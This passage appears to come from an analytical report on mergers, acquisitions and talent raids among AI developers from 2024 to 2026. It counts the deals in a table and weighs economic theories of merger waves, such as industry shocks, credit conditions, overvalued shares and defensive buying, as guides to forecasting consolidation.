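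A forecasting question that counts a deal only if the chief executive or head of research leaves would probably miss the Poolside deal, because the founders stayed while 109 others received offers. The question could also count the loss of half the research staff within six months, but companies may not publish the numbers needed to check this.

### Hiring without a deal

In 2025, Meta held talks to buy the startups Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, both AI developers founded by former OpenAI leaders, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search service. The talks never reached a formal offer, partly because of disagreements over price and strategy, according to The Verge's report *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence*.

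Meta has recruited the leaders of AI companies without buying the companies outright. A 2025 column in The Information mentions its pending recruitment of Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, and its $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Neuron Makers' *The Talent War* puts the Scale AI stake at about 49%. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. Although Meta formally took only a minority stake, the deal served much the same purpose as a licence-and-hire deal.

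Thinking Machines lost a co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, to Meta in late 2025, and several more senior researchers left in January 2026, some of them for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta had been offering pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars and in some cases billions. These moves would not appear in a count of mergers because no company was sold. By hiring a start-up's researchers one at a time, a rival can weaken it as much as a licence-and-hire deal would, without paying its investors.

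### Combinations of smaller firms

Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they would combine, and signed the agreement on 16 September. Both call it a merger, but a person familiar with the deal said that Cohere, the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha (Riehl 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

Cohere and Aleph Alpha want to sell to governments and businesses that would rather not depend on an American or Chinese supplier. Schwarz Group, a German retailer that already owns part of Aleph Alpha, has pledged €500 million to the combined company. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, adds that a group backed by the Canadian government might invest another $3 billion.

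The reported $20 billion value is nearly three times Cohere's $7 billion valuation a year earlier and more than 80 times its 2025 revenue of $240 million. Aleph Alpha had raised only about $126 million in venture funding, so its value can hardly explain the increase. Investors are probably paying for the prospect of government customers. Even if both investments arrive in full, they will equal about 3% of what Anthropic raised in November. That could sustain a specialist supplier but is unlikely to pay for models that match the leaders'.

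Mistral, which competes for the same customers, agreed in May to buy Emmi AI, a Viennese company of about 30 researchers that simulates physical processes such as heat and air flow. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion and stayed independent. Two companies in similar positions made different choices within two weeks, so high costs may not push every mid-tier developer into a merger.

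### Counting the deals

Leaving out talks, the bankruptcy and the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, the record contains sixteen deals.

| What the deal joined | Number | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| Two frontier developers | 0 | |
| A frontier developer and a richer parent | 1 | SpaceX–xAI |
| A smaller model developer and a richer company | 5 | Microsoft–Inflection, Amazon–Adept, Google–Character.AI, AMD–World Labs, Nvidia–Poolside |
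| Two smaller model developers | 1 | Cohere–Aleph Alpha |
| A larger company and a supplier of tools, data, chips, specialist AI or users | 9 | xAI–X, Meta–Scale AI, Google–Windsurf, Nvidia–Groq, Meta–Dreamer, Anthropic–Stainless, Google DeepMind–Contextual AI, Mistral–Emmi, SpaceX–Cursor |

The count of zero deals between frontier developers does not depend much on how "frontier" is defined. Google's deal with Character.AI comes closest to an exception because both companies trained large models, but Character.AI built its models for entertainment, and they did not compete with the best. Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha would not count even if Cohere were considered a frontier developer, because Aleph Alpha makes small language models.

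The count of one is less robust because it includes the SpaceX–xAI merger, which would not qualify as a change of control. If only changes of control count, none of the five leading American developers lost its independence in the three years after OpenAI's crisis.

The number of deals rose from three in 2024 to four in 2025 and nine in 2026. Several of the small 2026 deals are on the list because one article grouped them together, so some of that increase comes from how journalists collected the cases. There was one deal worth more than $1 billion in 2024, four in 2025, and four or five in 2026, depending on the price of Aleph Alpha. Most of the increase in deals of that size had happened by 2025.

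Chen calls the small purchases of spring 2026 a wave, claiming that four leading companies made such deals within eight business days, but only three of the deals fall in that period. Meta's deal with Dreamer, a start-up building personal AI agents, came two months earlier. Chen also chose the eight days after seeing the deals, and some period will always be the busiest, even without a wave.

### New entrants

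Founders have continued to start AI companies throughout this period. The most prominent new company of 2026 is Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, co-founded it after announcing in August that he was leaving Google after 27 years (SiliconANGLE, *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves*, 2026). His co-founders are Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le (凤凰网, *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了*, 2026). They want to build a system that can form hypotheses, design experiments and learn from the results.

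By December, Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round and hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, which cites the Financial Times. Google is a founding investor and provides the company's early computing power. Discovery Loop therefore increases the number of AI developers, but it has depended on an existing one from the start.

| Company | Founded | Money raised or valuation | What happened next |
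|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | 2024 | $1 billion valuation within months | Agreed to join AMD in 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $32 billion valuation in April 2025 | Chief executive left for Meta |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | $800 million stake held by Nvidia | Nvidia held early talks about buying it |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | $12 billion valuation in July 2025 | Lost several senior researchers, some to Meta and OpenAI |
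| Discovery Loop | 2026 | $1.2 billion raised | Hiring |

Of the four companies in this group that are more than a year old, one has agreed to a sale, one has discussed a sale with a shareholder, and two have lost leaders to larger rivals. All four had already raised large sums, so a large first round is weak evidence that a developer will stay independent.

Four of the thirteen developers that now lead or closely follow the frontier (xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) were founded in 2023, and none of the thirteen is younger. Newer companies may need more time, although Safe Superintelligence has already had more than two years. Some of the younger firms are working on narrower problems than general-purpose models.

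Cheaper computing could make entry easier again. The Information reported in December that chip rental prices were falling as server sellers unloaded their stock, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI. Amit Jain, chief executive of the video-generation company Luma AI, called the softer market a "welcome correction" for young developers.

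## Industry shocks and easy credit as causes of merger waves

Factories, patents and skilled staff tend to belong to firms that could use them well under past conditions. An industry shock, such as a new technology, a jump in costs or a change in the law, can make other firms better able to use them, and merging is a quick way to transfer them. Firms in an industry face the shock at about the same time, so their mergers bunch together. Economists call this explanation of merger waves "neoclassical" because it assumes that managers respond sensibly to real changes in their business.

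Gort (1969), in *An Economic Disturbance Theory of Mergers*, explained why a shock should lead to sales of companies. A company changes hands when an outsider values it more highly than its owners do. As Meng and Vijh (2017) summarise the argument in *Stock Merger Activity and Industry Performance*, a disturbance makes the future harder to predict, so investors' valuations spread further apart and more companies look cheap to somebody. But founders who expect more from their company than any outsider does will still refuse every offer.

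*The impact of industry shocks on takeover and restructuring activity* (Mitchell and Mulherin, 1996) examined 51 American industries between 1982 and 1989. In about half of them, at least half of the takeovers fell within a single two-year period, although takeovers in the whole market were spread more evenly. Industries with larger shocks to sales and employment had more takeovers. Mitchell and Mulherin linked the takeovers to deregulation, volatile energy prices, foreign competition and new ways of financing takeovers. *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers* (Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford, 2001) attributed nearly half of all merger activity since the late 1980s to deregulation alone.

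### How Harford identified waves

Shocks arrive at different times in different industries, so they cannot easily explain why many industries have merger waves at once. *What drives merger waves* (Harford, 2005) proposed that a shock gives firms a reason to merge, but a wave follows only if they can finance the deals. Harford called this second condition capital liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply firms can pay for large purchases.

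Harford first needed a test for whether an industry had had a wave:

1. He collected bids worth at least $50 million from 1981 to 2000, sorted the companies into 48 industries and treated each decade separately.
2. For each industry and decade, he found the 24 months with the most bids.
3. He simulated the decade 1,000 times. Each time he assigned the same number of bids to random months and noted the share that fell in the busiest 24.
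4. He called the real burst a wave if its share was higher than in 95% of the simulations.

Health care, for example, had 161 bids in the 1990s, 36% of them in the two years from May 1996. That exceeded the simulated threshold of 27%, so Harford counted it as a wave. He compared the busiest real period with the busiest simulated one because some period is always the busiest.

Harford's "What Drives Merger Waves?" (2005) identifies 35 waves in 28 industries. Those industries averaged 34.3 bids during a two-year wave and 7.8 in other two-year periods. With 96 combinations of industry and decade, chance would produce at most about five false waves.

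The AI deals of 2024–2026 would not pass Harford's test on their own. Thirteen of the sixteen deals came in the last two years, but if their timing were random, a two-year period chosen in advance would have about a one-in-six chance of containing thirteen or more. Over a full decade, the same deals would easily count as a wave, because few companies were building large AI models in 2017. The test therefore cannot distinguish a wave from ordinary growth in a young industry.

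### Measuring shocks and liquidity

Harford measured shocks using seven figures from company accounts: profit margin, return on assets, sales relative to assets, research spending, capital spending, sales growth and employment growth. For each industry and year, he took the median size of the change in each figure, ignoring direction because a collapse in sales can reorganise an industry as much as a boom. He then combined the seven into one index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures most of their shared movement. He recorded major deregulation separately, using a list in a textbook on regulation.

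He measured capital liquidity by the spread between the average interest rate on business loans and the federal funds rate, at which American banks lend to each other overnight. A wide spread indicates that lenders are cautious. The Federal Reserve asks loan officers directly whether they have tightened their standards, but it did not ask between 1984 and 1990. Earlier research had found that the spread closely follows the loan officers' answers.

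Harford classed capital as plentiful in years when the spread was lower than usual and the industry's market-to-book ratio (stock-market value divided by the accounting value of equity) was higher than usual for that industry. He classed it as tight in all other years.

### What the regressions found

Harford estimated the chance that a wave would start in an industry, using conditions at the end of the previous year. His main model without share-price variables was:

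ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.98 + 0.452S − 0.917(S × T) − 0.521R + 1.872D

Here p is the chance that a wave starts, S is the shock index, R is the loan spread in percentage points, T is 1 if capital is tight and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 after a major deregulation and 0 otherwise. The table gives p with R held at 1.5. An index of 2 represents a large shock.

| Shock index | Capital | Recent deregulation? | Chance that a wave starts |
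|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plentiful | No | 2.3% |
| 2 | Plentiful | No | 5.4% |
| 2 | Tight | No | 0.9% |
| 0 | Plentiful | Yes | 13% |
| 2 | Plentiful | Yes | 27% |

An industry shock more than doubles the chance of a merger wave when capital is plentiful, but has no statistically reliable effect when capital is tight. A spread one point wider cuts the odds of a wave by about 40%. Even with a shock and plentiful capital, a wave in the following year remains unlikely.

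The main rival explanation is that managers use overpriced shares to buy other companies. An industry's market-to-book ratio predicted waves when used alone, but its effect shrank by four-fifths and became statistically insignificant once Harford added shocks, deregulation and the loan spread. The correlation between predicted and actual waves was 0.08 with share-price variables only, 0.24 with economic variables only and 0.25 with both.

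Harford also found that companies bought more divisions of other companies for cash during waves. Some of these buyers paid for whole companies with shares in the same year. A manager whose only aim was to spend overpriced shares would have no reason to also buy divisions for cash.

Harford's definition of tight capital already includes the market-to-book ratio, so high share prices might explain some of the effect he credits to liquidity. Meng and Vijh also point out that 33 of the 35 waves started in 1985–1987 or 1996–1999. The sample has 960 combinations of industry and year but only two main periods of easy finance, and many other things were happening in both.

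### A replication and two objections

Soegiharto (2008), in *Drivers of Merger Waves*, repeated the study with completed mergers between listed companies from 1990 to 2001 and found 25 waves. The loan spread and deregulation still predicted the waves, but so did the market-to-book ratio, even with the other variables included. The shock index was no longer significant in that full model.

This is a weaker test than Harford's because all 25 waves started between 1995 and early 1999. Credit was easy and share prices were high during that boom, so the sample can hardly separate their effects. Soegiharto's estimated effect of the spread is also more than twelve times Harford's, so a forecaster should trust the direction of these effects more than their size. The two studies' findings agree on deregulation and easy credit but differ on general business shocks and share prices.

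*The Determinants of Merger Waves*, a working paper that compares four explanations, raises two objections to Harford's account. First, if shocks hit industries all the time, they determine only which industries join a wave, and easy money explains the wave itself. Second, companies can merge without borrowing. Suppose company A is worth 100 and has 100 shares, company B is worth 50, and together they would be worth 180. If A gives B's owners 60 new shares, each of the 160 shares is worth 1.125. A's owners then have 112.5 and B's owners have 67.5, so both groups gain without a loan.

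Harford accepts that share swaps do not need bank credit and treats the spread as a sign of how easy financing is in general. That does not fully answer the objection, because he does not show why a fairly priced share swap would need to wait for easier financing. This matters for AI because SpaceX bought xAI with shares and AMD is buying World Labs the same way, so expensive loans would not have stopped either deal.

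Saravia (2014), in *Merger Waves and the Austrian Business Cycle Theory*, argues instead that bank lending directly causes merger waves. Cheap loans lead companies to start more projects than the economy has workers and materials for, so they buy one another to get those resources. On this view, an industry shock is mostly a justification for high prices.

Saravia reports that the value of announced American mergers rose from $676 billion in 1995 to $2.14 trillion in 1999, then fell to $521 billion in 2002. Between 2010 and 2013 the annual number of deals stayed close to 10,500, even though share prices recovered and money was plentiful. Saravia attributes this to the new money not reaching companies as loans for investment. Those years also fit Harford's view that liquidity alone does not start a wave.

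### Waves that spread between industries

A shock can also reach an industry through its customers or suppliers. *The Importance of Industry Links in Merger Waves* (Ahern and Harford, 2014) compares trade between 471 American industries with 51,002 mergers from 1986 to 2010. Pairs of industries that barely traded with each other averaged 0.11 mergers over the period, while pairs with strong trade links averaged 12.5. Part of that gap must reflect size, because large industries trade more and contain more companies to buy. After controlling for size and other differences, Ahern and Harford found that a one-standard-deviation increase in trade links raised the odds of another merger by 6–20%.

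Mergers also spread without firms buying their customers or suppliers. When merger activity among an industry's customers rose by a similar amount, the number of other industries with which that industry had unusually many mergers roughly doubled the next year. The effect of suppliers' mergers was about twice as large. Mergers in industries three or four links away had an effect only after two or three years.

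Ahern and Harford use American timber as an example. In 1990 the northern spotted owl gained legal protection, and much of the federal forest in the Pacific Northwest was later closed to logging. Oregon's harvest fell by about half. Sawmills began a merger wave in 1994, forest nurseries followed in about 1996, and mergers among loggers and pulp mills peaked in 1999 and 2000. Even a forecaster who identified the shock in 1990 would have waited four years for the first wave.

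For frontier developers, the equivalent links are to suppliers such as chipmakers and cloud companies, and to customers such as software companies. Ahern and Harford found that when research spending was high, the buyer tended to come from an industry that was a large customer or supplier of the target's industry. AMD's purchase of World Labs, which had already begun adapting its models to AMD's chips, fits this pattern. *Trade Relationships, Indirect Economic Links, and Mergers* similarly reports that individual firms with major trading partners are much less likely to merge with companies outside those relationships. If Anthropic ever sold itself, this evidence suggests the buyer would more likely be a supplier such as Amazon or Google than a company it does not trade with.

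### Which shocks would make AI developers combine?

Not every shock makes mergers necessary. If demand is growing, a company can build new capacity or buy a company that already has it. If the industry has too much capacity, firms have to merge, shrink or close. The table applies this distinction to shocks that frontier developers have faced or might face.

| Shock | Type | Most likely response |
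|---|---|---|
| Each new model costs more to train | Technological | Investment while developers can raise money; mergers once some cannot |
| New methods make capable models cheaper to build | Technological | Investment and new entrants |
| Customers want finished tools as well as models | Technological | Purchases of smaller companies, such as Cursor |
| Sales fall short of the computing that developers have reserved | Economic | Mergers, withdrawals and closures |
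| Governments impose expensive safety or security requirements | Regulatory | Mergers or withdrawals among smaller developers |
| Governments want a supplier of their own | Regulatory | Mergers of smaller developers, such as Cohere and Aleph Alpha, but fewer sales to foreign buyers |
| Competition authorities relax merger review | Regulatory | Mergers that the owners already wanted |

The closest precedent for rising training costs in Harford's sample is the pharmaceutical merger wave that began in October 1998, which press reports attributed to mid-sized companies merging to afford the growing cost of developing drugs. Mistral and Cohere are in a similar position, though government support may let them delay merging. Anthropic is not in that position because it recently raised money by selling shares.

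Cheaper methods of developing AI could lead to mergers later. *Economic Shocks, Competition and Merger Activity* reports that new technology increases mergers by bringing in new companies and widening the gap between firms with good and bad production methods. The number of developers could therefore rise for some years before it falls, so a forecaster who took the rise as evidence against consolidation could be wrong.

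A shortfall in sales would be the clearest reason for leading developers to merge. Steel companies merged in the late 1990s after demand from Asia collapsed and prices fell. A similar fall in demand would leave AI developers with bills for reserved computing that they could not use profitably. A merger would let two developers serve their customers with one set of models and cancel one of their training programmes, but it would not cancel the computing contracts.

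### When capital is plentiful and when it dries up

In Harford's model, plentiful capital makes a wave more likely because buyers can afford to act. In frontier AI, it also helps potential targets stay independent. While capital is plentiful, larger companies will probably buy many smaller ones, and the leaders will rarely or never merge with each other. The deals of 2024–2026 fit this pattern, but they are only modest evidence for the theory because the prediction was made after the deals.

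If capital became scarce for everyone, purchases meant for expansion should fall quickly, but mergers to remove excess capacity might continue. Harford reasoned that tight capital should matter less to firms in a shrinking industry because they cannot choose to build instead. His estimates support this only weakly. The estimated effect of tight capital was smaller for such shocks, but its p-value was 0.15, which neither establishes the effect nor rules it out.

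Leading developers would be most likely to combine if some of them lost access to capital and others did not. If investors lost confidence in AI companies, Google and Meta could still afford to buy competitors, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have to sell. Harford's national loan spread might not reflect this difference at all. A forecaster should therefore track each developer's access to capital separately and consider whether competition authorities would allow the remaining buyers to make acquisitions.

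The theory gives only a rough idea of how soon a wave follows a shock. In Soegiharto's list of deregulated industries, merger waves started one to six years after the law changed. If ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was the shock, the same range would put the start of a wave between late 2023 and late 2028.

### Recognising a shock in advance

Harford took his explanation for each wave from news reports published during it, when reporters already knew that companies were merging and were looking for reasons. His whole explanation for the computer industry's 1998 wave was "Internet", though the internet had been changing that industry for several years. Twenty of his 48 industries had no wave in either decade, and some of them must also have had new technologies, price swings and recessions that nobody now lists as shocks.

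The index avoids this problem because Harford calculated it from accounts that came before each wave, but it would not help much with frontier AI. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters of 2026, and its spending has also grown enormously. An index based on the size of these changes would probably show a shock in every recent year, so it could not show when a wave would start.

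Deregulation is easier to recognise because laws have dates. Harford's tables show eleven cases in which an industry went through major deregulation during a decade, and a merger wave followed within the same decade in ten of them. In the other 85 combinations of industry and decade, there were 25 waves, or 29%. But Ovtchinnikov (2011) defines economic deregulation as the removal of controls on entry, exit, prices and quantities, and American AI developers have operated without such controls, so 29% is the better starting point for them. That rate is for waves of dozens of bids across a whole industry, so the starting estimate for a merger between two of the five leading developers should be much lower.

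A forecaster can still use the theory by listing candidate shocks before any mergers happen. Each entry needs a date, a measurable threshold (such as two consecutive quarters of falling revenue at a leading developer), and the number of years allowed for a wave to follow. Shocks that are not followed by a wave within that time stay on the list and count against the theory.

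## High share prices and fear of rivals as causes of merger waves

Rhodes-Kropf, Robinson and Viswanathan note in *Valuation waves and merger activity* that each of the five great American merger waves up to 2000 ended with a steep fall in share prices. Harford found that share prices added almost nothing to his forecasts once he allowed for industry shocks and the cost of credit. Other economists think differences in share prices set off waves directly, or that managers buy companies because they fear what their rivals will do. Both ideas are relevant to AI, because Anthropic and SpaceX can now pay with highly priced, freely traded shares, and there are few companies worth buying.

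### Buying a company like a machine

Economists define a company's Q as its market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If Q is 2, investors value each $1 of equipment at $2 once the company owns it, so the company has good reason to buy more. In *The Q-Theory of Mergers*, Jovanovic and Rousseau extend this reasoning to buying whole companies.

In their model, a firm with productivity z and capital K produces zK, and a buyer applies its own productivity to the capital it buys. If a firm with a productivity of 3 buys one with a productivity of 1 and 10 units of capital, output rises by (3 − 1) × 10 = 20. The gain is largest when very good firms buy very poor ones. Mergers should therefore be more common when firms' Qs are far apart, even if the average Q is ordinary.

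Buying a company also carries a fixed cost, so a firm buys other firms only when it wants to grow a lot, and otherwise buys equipment. In American data for 1971–2000, firms spent more on acquisitions than on direct investment only when they were roughly doubling their capacity. A firm's spending on acquisitions responded 2.6 times as strongly to its Q as its direct investment did.

The evidence on timing is weaker. The gap in Q between heavy acquirers and their targets correlated at only 0.12 with acquisitions in the following year and 0.31 with acquisitions three years later. Differences in Q widened before the waves of 1900, the 1920s, the 1980s and the 1990s, but not before the 1960s wave.

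*The Determinants of Merger Waves* points out a difficulty for this theory, which is that buyers in the late 1990s took over expensive companies when they could have ordered new equipment instead. New equipment costs $1 for each $1 of assets, by definition, but the average Q of companies that agreed to a friendly takeover reached 1.5, and buyers paid premiums of up to 50% on top. The difficulty is smaller for AI developers, because they cannot order an experienced research team from a supplier. But they can hire the team without paying for the company, as Meta has done.

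Nobody can calculate a useful Q for an AI developer, because its accounts barely record its most valuable assets. The ratio of a company's value to its revenue is a rough substitute. Investors value Anthropic at about 22 times its annual revenue and OpenAI at about 25 times. The reported value of Cohere and Aleph Alpha together is more than 80 times Cohere's 2025 revenue, and that revenue would have to nearly quadruple to bring the multiple down to Anthropic's. The smaller company is more expensive relative to its revenue, so under the theory the leaders have little reason to buy it.

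Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004), in *Mergers as Reallocation*, predict that new technology will make firms close before it makes them merge, and they found this order in American data for 1890–1930 and 1970–2000. No leading AI developer has closed yet.

### Paying with overpriced shares

Misvaluation is a gap between a company's share price and what its shares are worth on fundamentals. Shleifer and Vishny's *Stock market driven acquisitions* (2003) assumes that investors misprice shares and that managers know it. The manager of an overpriced company can then swap some of its shares for another company's assets before the price falls. To isolate this motive, the paper also assumes that mergers create no value.

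Here is an example with invented figures.

| | Buyer | Target | Combined company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market value before the deal | 300 | 60 | |
| Stock-market value after the deal | | | 375 |
| Long-run worth | 100 | 50 | 150 |

1. The buyer offers new shares worth 75, a premium of 25%.
2. Investors like the explanation for the merger and value the combined company at 375, which is 15 more than the two were worth apart.
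3. The target's owners receive 75/375, or 20% of the company. The buyer's owners keep 80%, which is still worth 300.
4. Share prices later fall to fundamentals. The buyer's owners have 80% of 150, or 120, instead of the 100 they would have had alone. The target's owners have 30 instead of 50.

The buyer's shares still lose 60% of their value, but they would have lost two-thirds without the deal. A fall in the buyer's share price therefore doesn't prove that the deal hurt its shareholders. If the buyer had paid 75 in cash for a company worth 50, it would have lost 25, so cash makes sense only when the target is underpriced.

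Shleifer and Vishny suggest that targets agree to be bought because some owners want to sell up quickly and buyers reward some target managers personally. In the example, an owner who sells the new shares at once gets 75 for something that had been priced at 60. Chicago Booth's *A Phenomenon of the Market* gives the case of small firms that sold themselves to the network-equipment maker Cisco, whose shares were much easier to sell than their own. In Rhodes-Kropf and Viswanathan's explanation, owners cannot tell how much of a generous offer reflects real savings and how much reflects an overheated market, so they accept too often in a boom.

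A stronger objection to the theory is that the buyer in the same example could do better by selling shares for cash. Suppose it sells new shares to investors for 75 in cash and merges with nobody. In the long run it is worth 175, and its original owners have 80% of that, or 140, compared with 120 from the merger. The merger would match the cash sale only if investors valued the combined company at 1,125, about three times what the two were worth apart. Shleifer and Vishny reply that a company that sells shares and holds the cash may alarm investors, while acquisitions help to justify a high price.

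That reply does not work well for frontier developers. Investors already know that these companies need enormous sums for computing, so Anthropic could raise $93.5 billion without needing a merger to justify the share sale. If AI shares are overpriced, the leaders have more reason to sell theirs for cash than to use them to buy rivals.

Shares are still convenient for smaller purchases. Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta can offer shares that recipients can sell on a stock exchange. OpenAI's shares are harder to sell until it lists. Anthropic's founders could also protect their voting majority by paying in non-voting shares, like those Amazon and Google hold.

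Of the sixteen AI deals since 2024, at least three used shares: xAI's purchase of X, SpaceX's purchase of xAI and AMD's purchase of World Labs. Elon Musk controlled both sides of the first two, so he was unlikely to be taking advantage of the seller. Most of the other deals involved licence fees or outright investments, whereas buyers trying to offload overpriced shares would probably pay with them.

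In a merger among the leaders, relative prices matter more than absolute ones. At their latest valuations, a share swap would give Anthropic's owners about 55% of a merged company and OpenAI's owners 45%. If both companies were overpriced to the same degree, neither side would gain from the mispricing. Either company would cost more than $1 trillion in cash, which hardly any buyer could pay. Even in a share swap, the owners may never agree on a split if each side believes in its own valuation. Tesla and SpaceX, for example, ended their talks over price.

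### Splitting the market-to-book ratio

A high market-to-book ratio may mean that a company's shares are overpriced or that it has excellent prospects. Rhodes-Kropf and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting the ratio into three parts:

m − b = [m − v(θ; αₜ)] + [v(θ; αₜ) − v(θ; α)] + [v(θ; α) − b]

Here m and b are the logarithms of a company's market value and book value. The function v estimates the logarithm of what the company should be worth from its accounts, θ, using either its industry's valuation multiples in that year, αₜ, or the industry's average multiples over the whole period, α. The first bracket is firm error, the second is sector error and the third is long-run value.

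Suppose a company has a book value of $1 billion and a market value of $4 billion. This year's multiples for its industry imply a value of $2.5 billion, and the long-run multiples imply $2 billion. Without logarithms, its market-to-book ratio of 4 is the product of a firm error of 1.6, a sector error of 1.25 and a long-run value-to-book ratio of 2. The company is expensive for its industry, which is itself expensive compared with its long-run level.

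To get the multiples, Rhodes-Kropf and colleagues sorted companies into 12 industries. For each industry and year, they regressed market value on book value, net income and debt. They applied the results to about 4,000 takeover targets and their buyers from 1977 to 2000. The table converts their average firm errors into percentages.

| How the buyer paid | Buyer's price relative to its industry | Target's price relative to its industry |
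|---|---|---|
| Entirely in shares | 55% above | 5% above |
| Entirely in cash | 34% above | 8% below |
| All deals | 38% above | 3% above |

These figures match the misvaluation theory closely. Sector error was also higher for companies in mergers than for others. But companies with low long-run value bought companies with higher long-run value, which Rhodes-Kropf and colleagues call a puzzle for existing theory. They raise the possibility that managers with inflated shares buy companies with real prospects to justify their share price.

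"Error" may be too strong a word, because a company can deserve a higher price than its accounts suggest. The method also uses prices from later years to decide what was normal. The results hold for deals before 1996, when the researchers had at least five later years to compare with, but those later prices aren't available in the middle of a boom. The split is not yet useful for frontier AI, because too few developers have been listed for long enough to establish a long-run multiple.

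### Buying so as not to be bought

Some managers buy companies mainly to keep their own jobs. Gorton, Kahl and Rosen (2006), in *Eat or Be Eaten*, consider an industry where a change in technology or regulation may soon make mergers profitable. The largest firm would then buy the second largest. The second firm's manager can prevent this by buying the third firm now, which makes the combined firm too big for anyone to buy. The manager does so if:

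w > 0.5αC₂ + α((1 − ρ)/ρ)C₃

The manager values staying in charge at w and owns a fraction α of the second firm. C₂ and C₃ are the values of the second and third firms, and ρ, which is below one half, is the probability that the change happens. The first term on the right is the manager's share of the takeover premium that the firm gives up. The second is the manager's share of the loss if the change doesn't happen and the purchase proves worthless, adjusted for how likely that is.

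Suppose the three firms are worth $100 billion, $80 billion and $30 billion. A manager who owns 0.1% of the second firm and sees a 40% chance of the change will buy the third firm if staying in charge is worth more than $85 million to them. At a 20% chance the threshold is $160 million, so the purchase becomes more attractive as the change becomes more likely. Even at a 40% chance, a founder who owns 10% would buy the third firm only if staying in charge were worth more than $8.5 billion to them.

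These races are more likely among firms of similar size, because almost any purchase makes the buyer safe from takeover. If five firms are worth 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80, any two combined are worth more than the largest. Each purchase also removes a possible partner and leaves the remaining firms more exposed, so they hurry to buy too. In the five-firm version of the model, two unprofitable mergers can take place and prevent the single profitable one. If one firm is worth 100 and the others 20 or less, no purchase makes a smaller firm safe. Growing only makes it a more attractive target, so managers who want to stay independent buy nothing.

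Gorton and colleagues tested the importance of firm size using data on American companies from 1983 to 2003. They counted a firm as medium-sized if its assets were between 5% and 30% of those of the largest firm in its industry. In an average year, 11.8% of firms made an acquisition. When the share of medium-sized firms in an industry was one standard deviation higher, the chance that a firm made an acquisition was 2.2 percentage points higher. The result supports the theory but doesn't show why firms made acquisitions, since medium-sized firms may also have the most to gain from lower costs.

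The five leading AI developers have little reason to fear a takeover, because their founders, or the nonprofit in OpenAI's case, can in practice refuse one. OpenAI also could not overtake Anthropic's valuation by buying a smaller developer such as Mistral or Cohere, because it would need one worth about $250 billion and neither is worth a tenth of that. Mistral and Cohere are much closer to each other in size, and each agreed to a European deal in the spring of 2026. But Mistral's deal, which brought in about 30 researchers from Emmi AI, is very unlikely to have deterred a buyer.

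The leaders have more reason to fear losing a target to a rival. *Strategic merger waves* (Toxvaerd, 2008) models buyers who compete for a few targets. Each can buy now or wait for better conditions and risk losing the target. AI companies worth buying for their technology are similarly scarce, because there are few popular coding tools and few teams that have trained large models. Google made a deal with Windsurf as soon as OpenAI's purchase fell through, while SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor and could wait without that risk.

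Fridolfsson and Stennek (2001), in *Why Mergers Reduce Profits and Raise Share Prices*, show that a company can gain from a merger that lowers its profits if its partner would otherwise merge with a rival and hurt it more. Its share price rises because investors no longer fear that it will be left out. If Google tried to take over Anthropic, Amazon might bid to keep Anthropic from its rival, since Amazon earns a fee on Claude sales through its cloud.

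### Which evidence favours which theory

*The Determinants of Merger Waves* tested four explanations on American mergers from 1981 to 1999. Overpriced shares and managers' wish to run larger companies could account for the waves, but industry shocks and q-theory could not. *Market Optimism and Merger Waves*, by Gugler, Mueller and colleagues, develops the explanation based on managers' wish to run larger companies. A bad acquisition normally lowers the buyer's share price and exposes its managers to a takeover. In a boom, investors forgive almost any deal, so managers make more bad ones.

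Gugler and colleagues found that companies made more acquisitions when markets were optimistic, and that those acquisitions brought the buyers' shareholders lower returns. Misvaluation and managerial ambition could each explain low returns, but mergers caused by misvaluation only move wealth between groups of shareholders, whereas those driven by a manager's ambition can destroy it. Founders who control an AI company face no takeover threat, so a sell-off by investors restrains them less than it would other managers.

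The same researchers reinterpret Harford's evidence on credit, which relies on the loan spread. They point out that the real interest rate on business loans rose during both waves they studied. They interpret a narrow spread as a sign of optimism among lenders, which would mean Harford's result partly supports the behavioural theories he rejected. This is hard to settle with data, because optimistic lenders also make finance easier to get.

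A few findings are harder for one theory to explain than for another.

| Finding | Theory it fits best | Theory it troubles |
|---|---|---|
| Companies bought more divisions for cash during waves (Harford) | Shocks and credit | Misvaluation |
| Failed deals had a wider gap in market-to-book ratio between buyer and target than completed deals (Rhodes-Kropf and colleagues) | Misvaluation | Q-theory |
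| Industries with more medium-sized firms had more acquisitions (Gorton and colleagues) | Defensive buying | None, but the others did not predict it |
| Companies with low long-run value bought companies with high long-run value (Rhodes-Kropf and colleagues) | Managers' pursuit of growth | Q-theory |

Rhodes-Kropf and colleagues found that sector error and long-run value together explained only about 15% of the variation in Harford's industry waves. Within those waves, however, the most overpriced fifth of companies made almost half of the acquisitions and accounted for over 65% of the spending. It seems that shocks influence when an industry consolidates more than share prices do, but that share prices have more influence on which companies buy.

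Blunck and Bartholdy, in *What drives European public and private merger waves?*, applied Harford's test to 23,157 European mergers from 1995 to 2004. They found 26 industry waves among listed companies and 25 among unlisted ones, but the two coincided in only nine cases. Overvaluation better explained the waves among listed companies, and economic shocks better explained those among unlisted ones. By that pattern, different causes would drive mergers by Anthropic and by OpenAI, which is unlisted. But unlisted European firms had no share price to exploit, while investors value OpenAI at every funding round, so OpenAI probably behaves more like a listed company.

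### Where the theories disagree about timing

The theories give different forecasts in three situations that AI developers could plausibly face.

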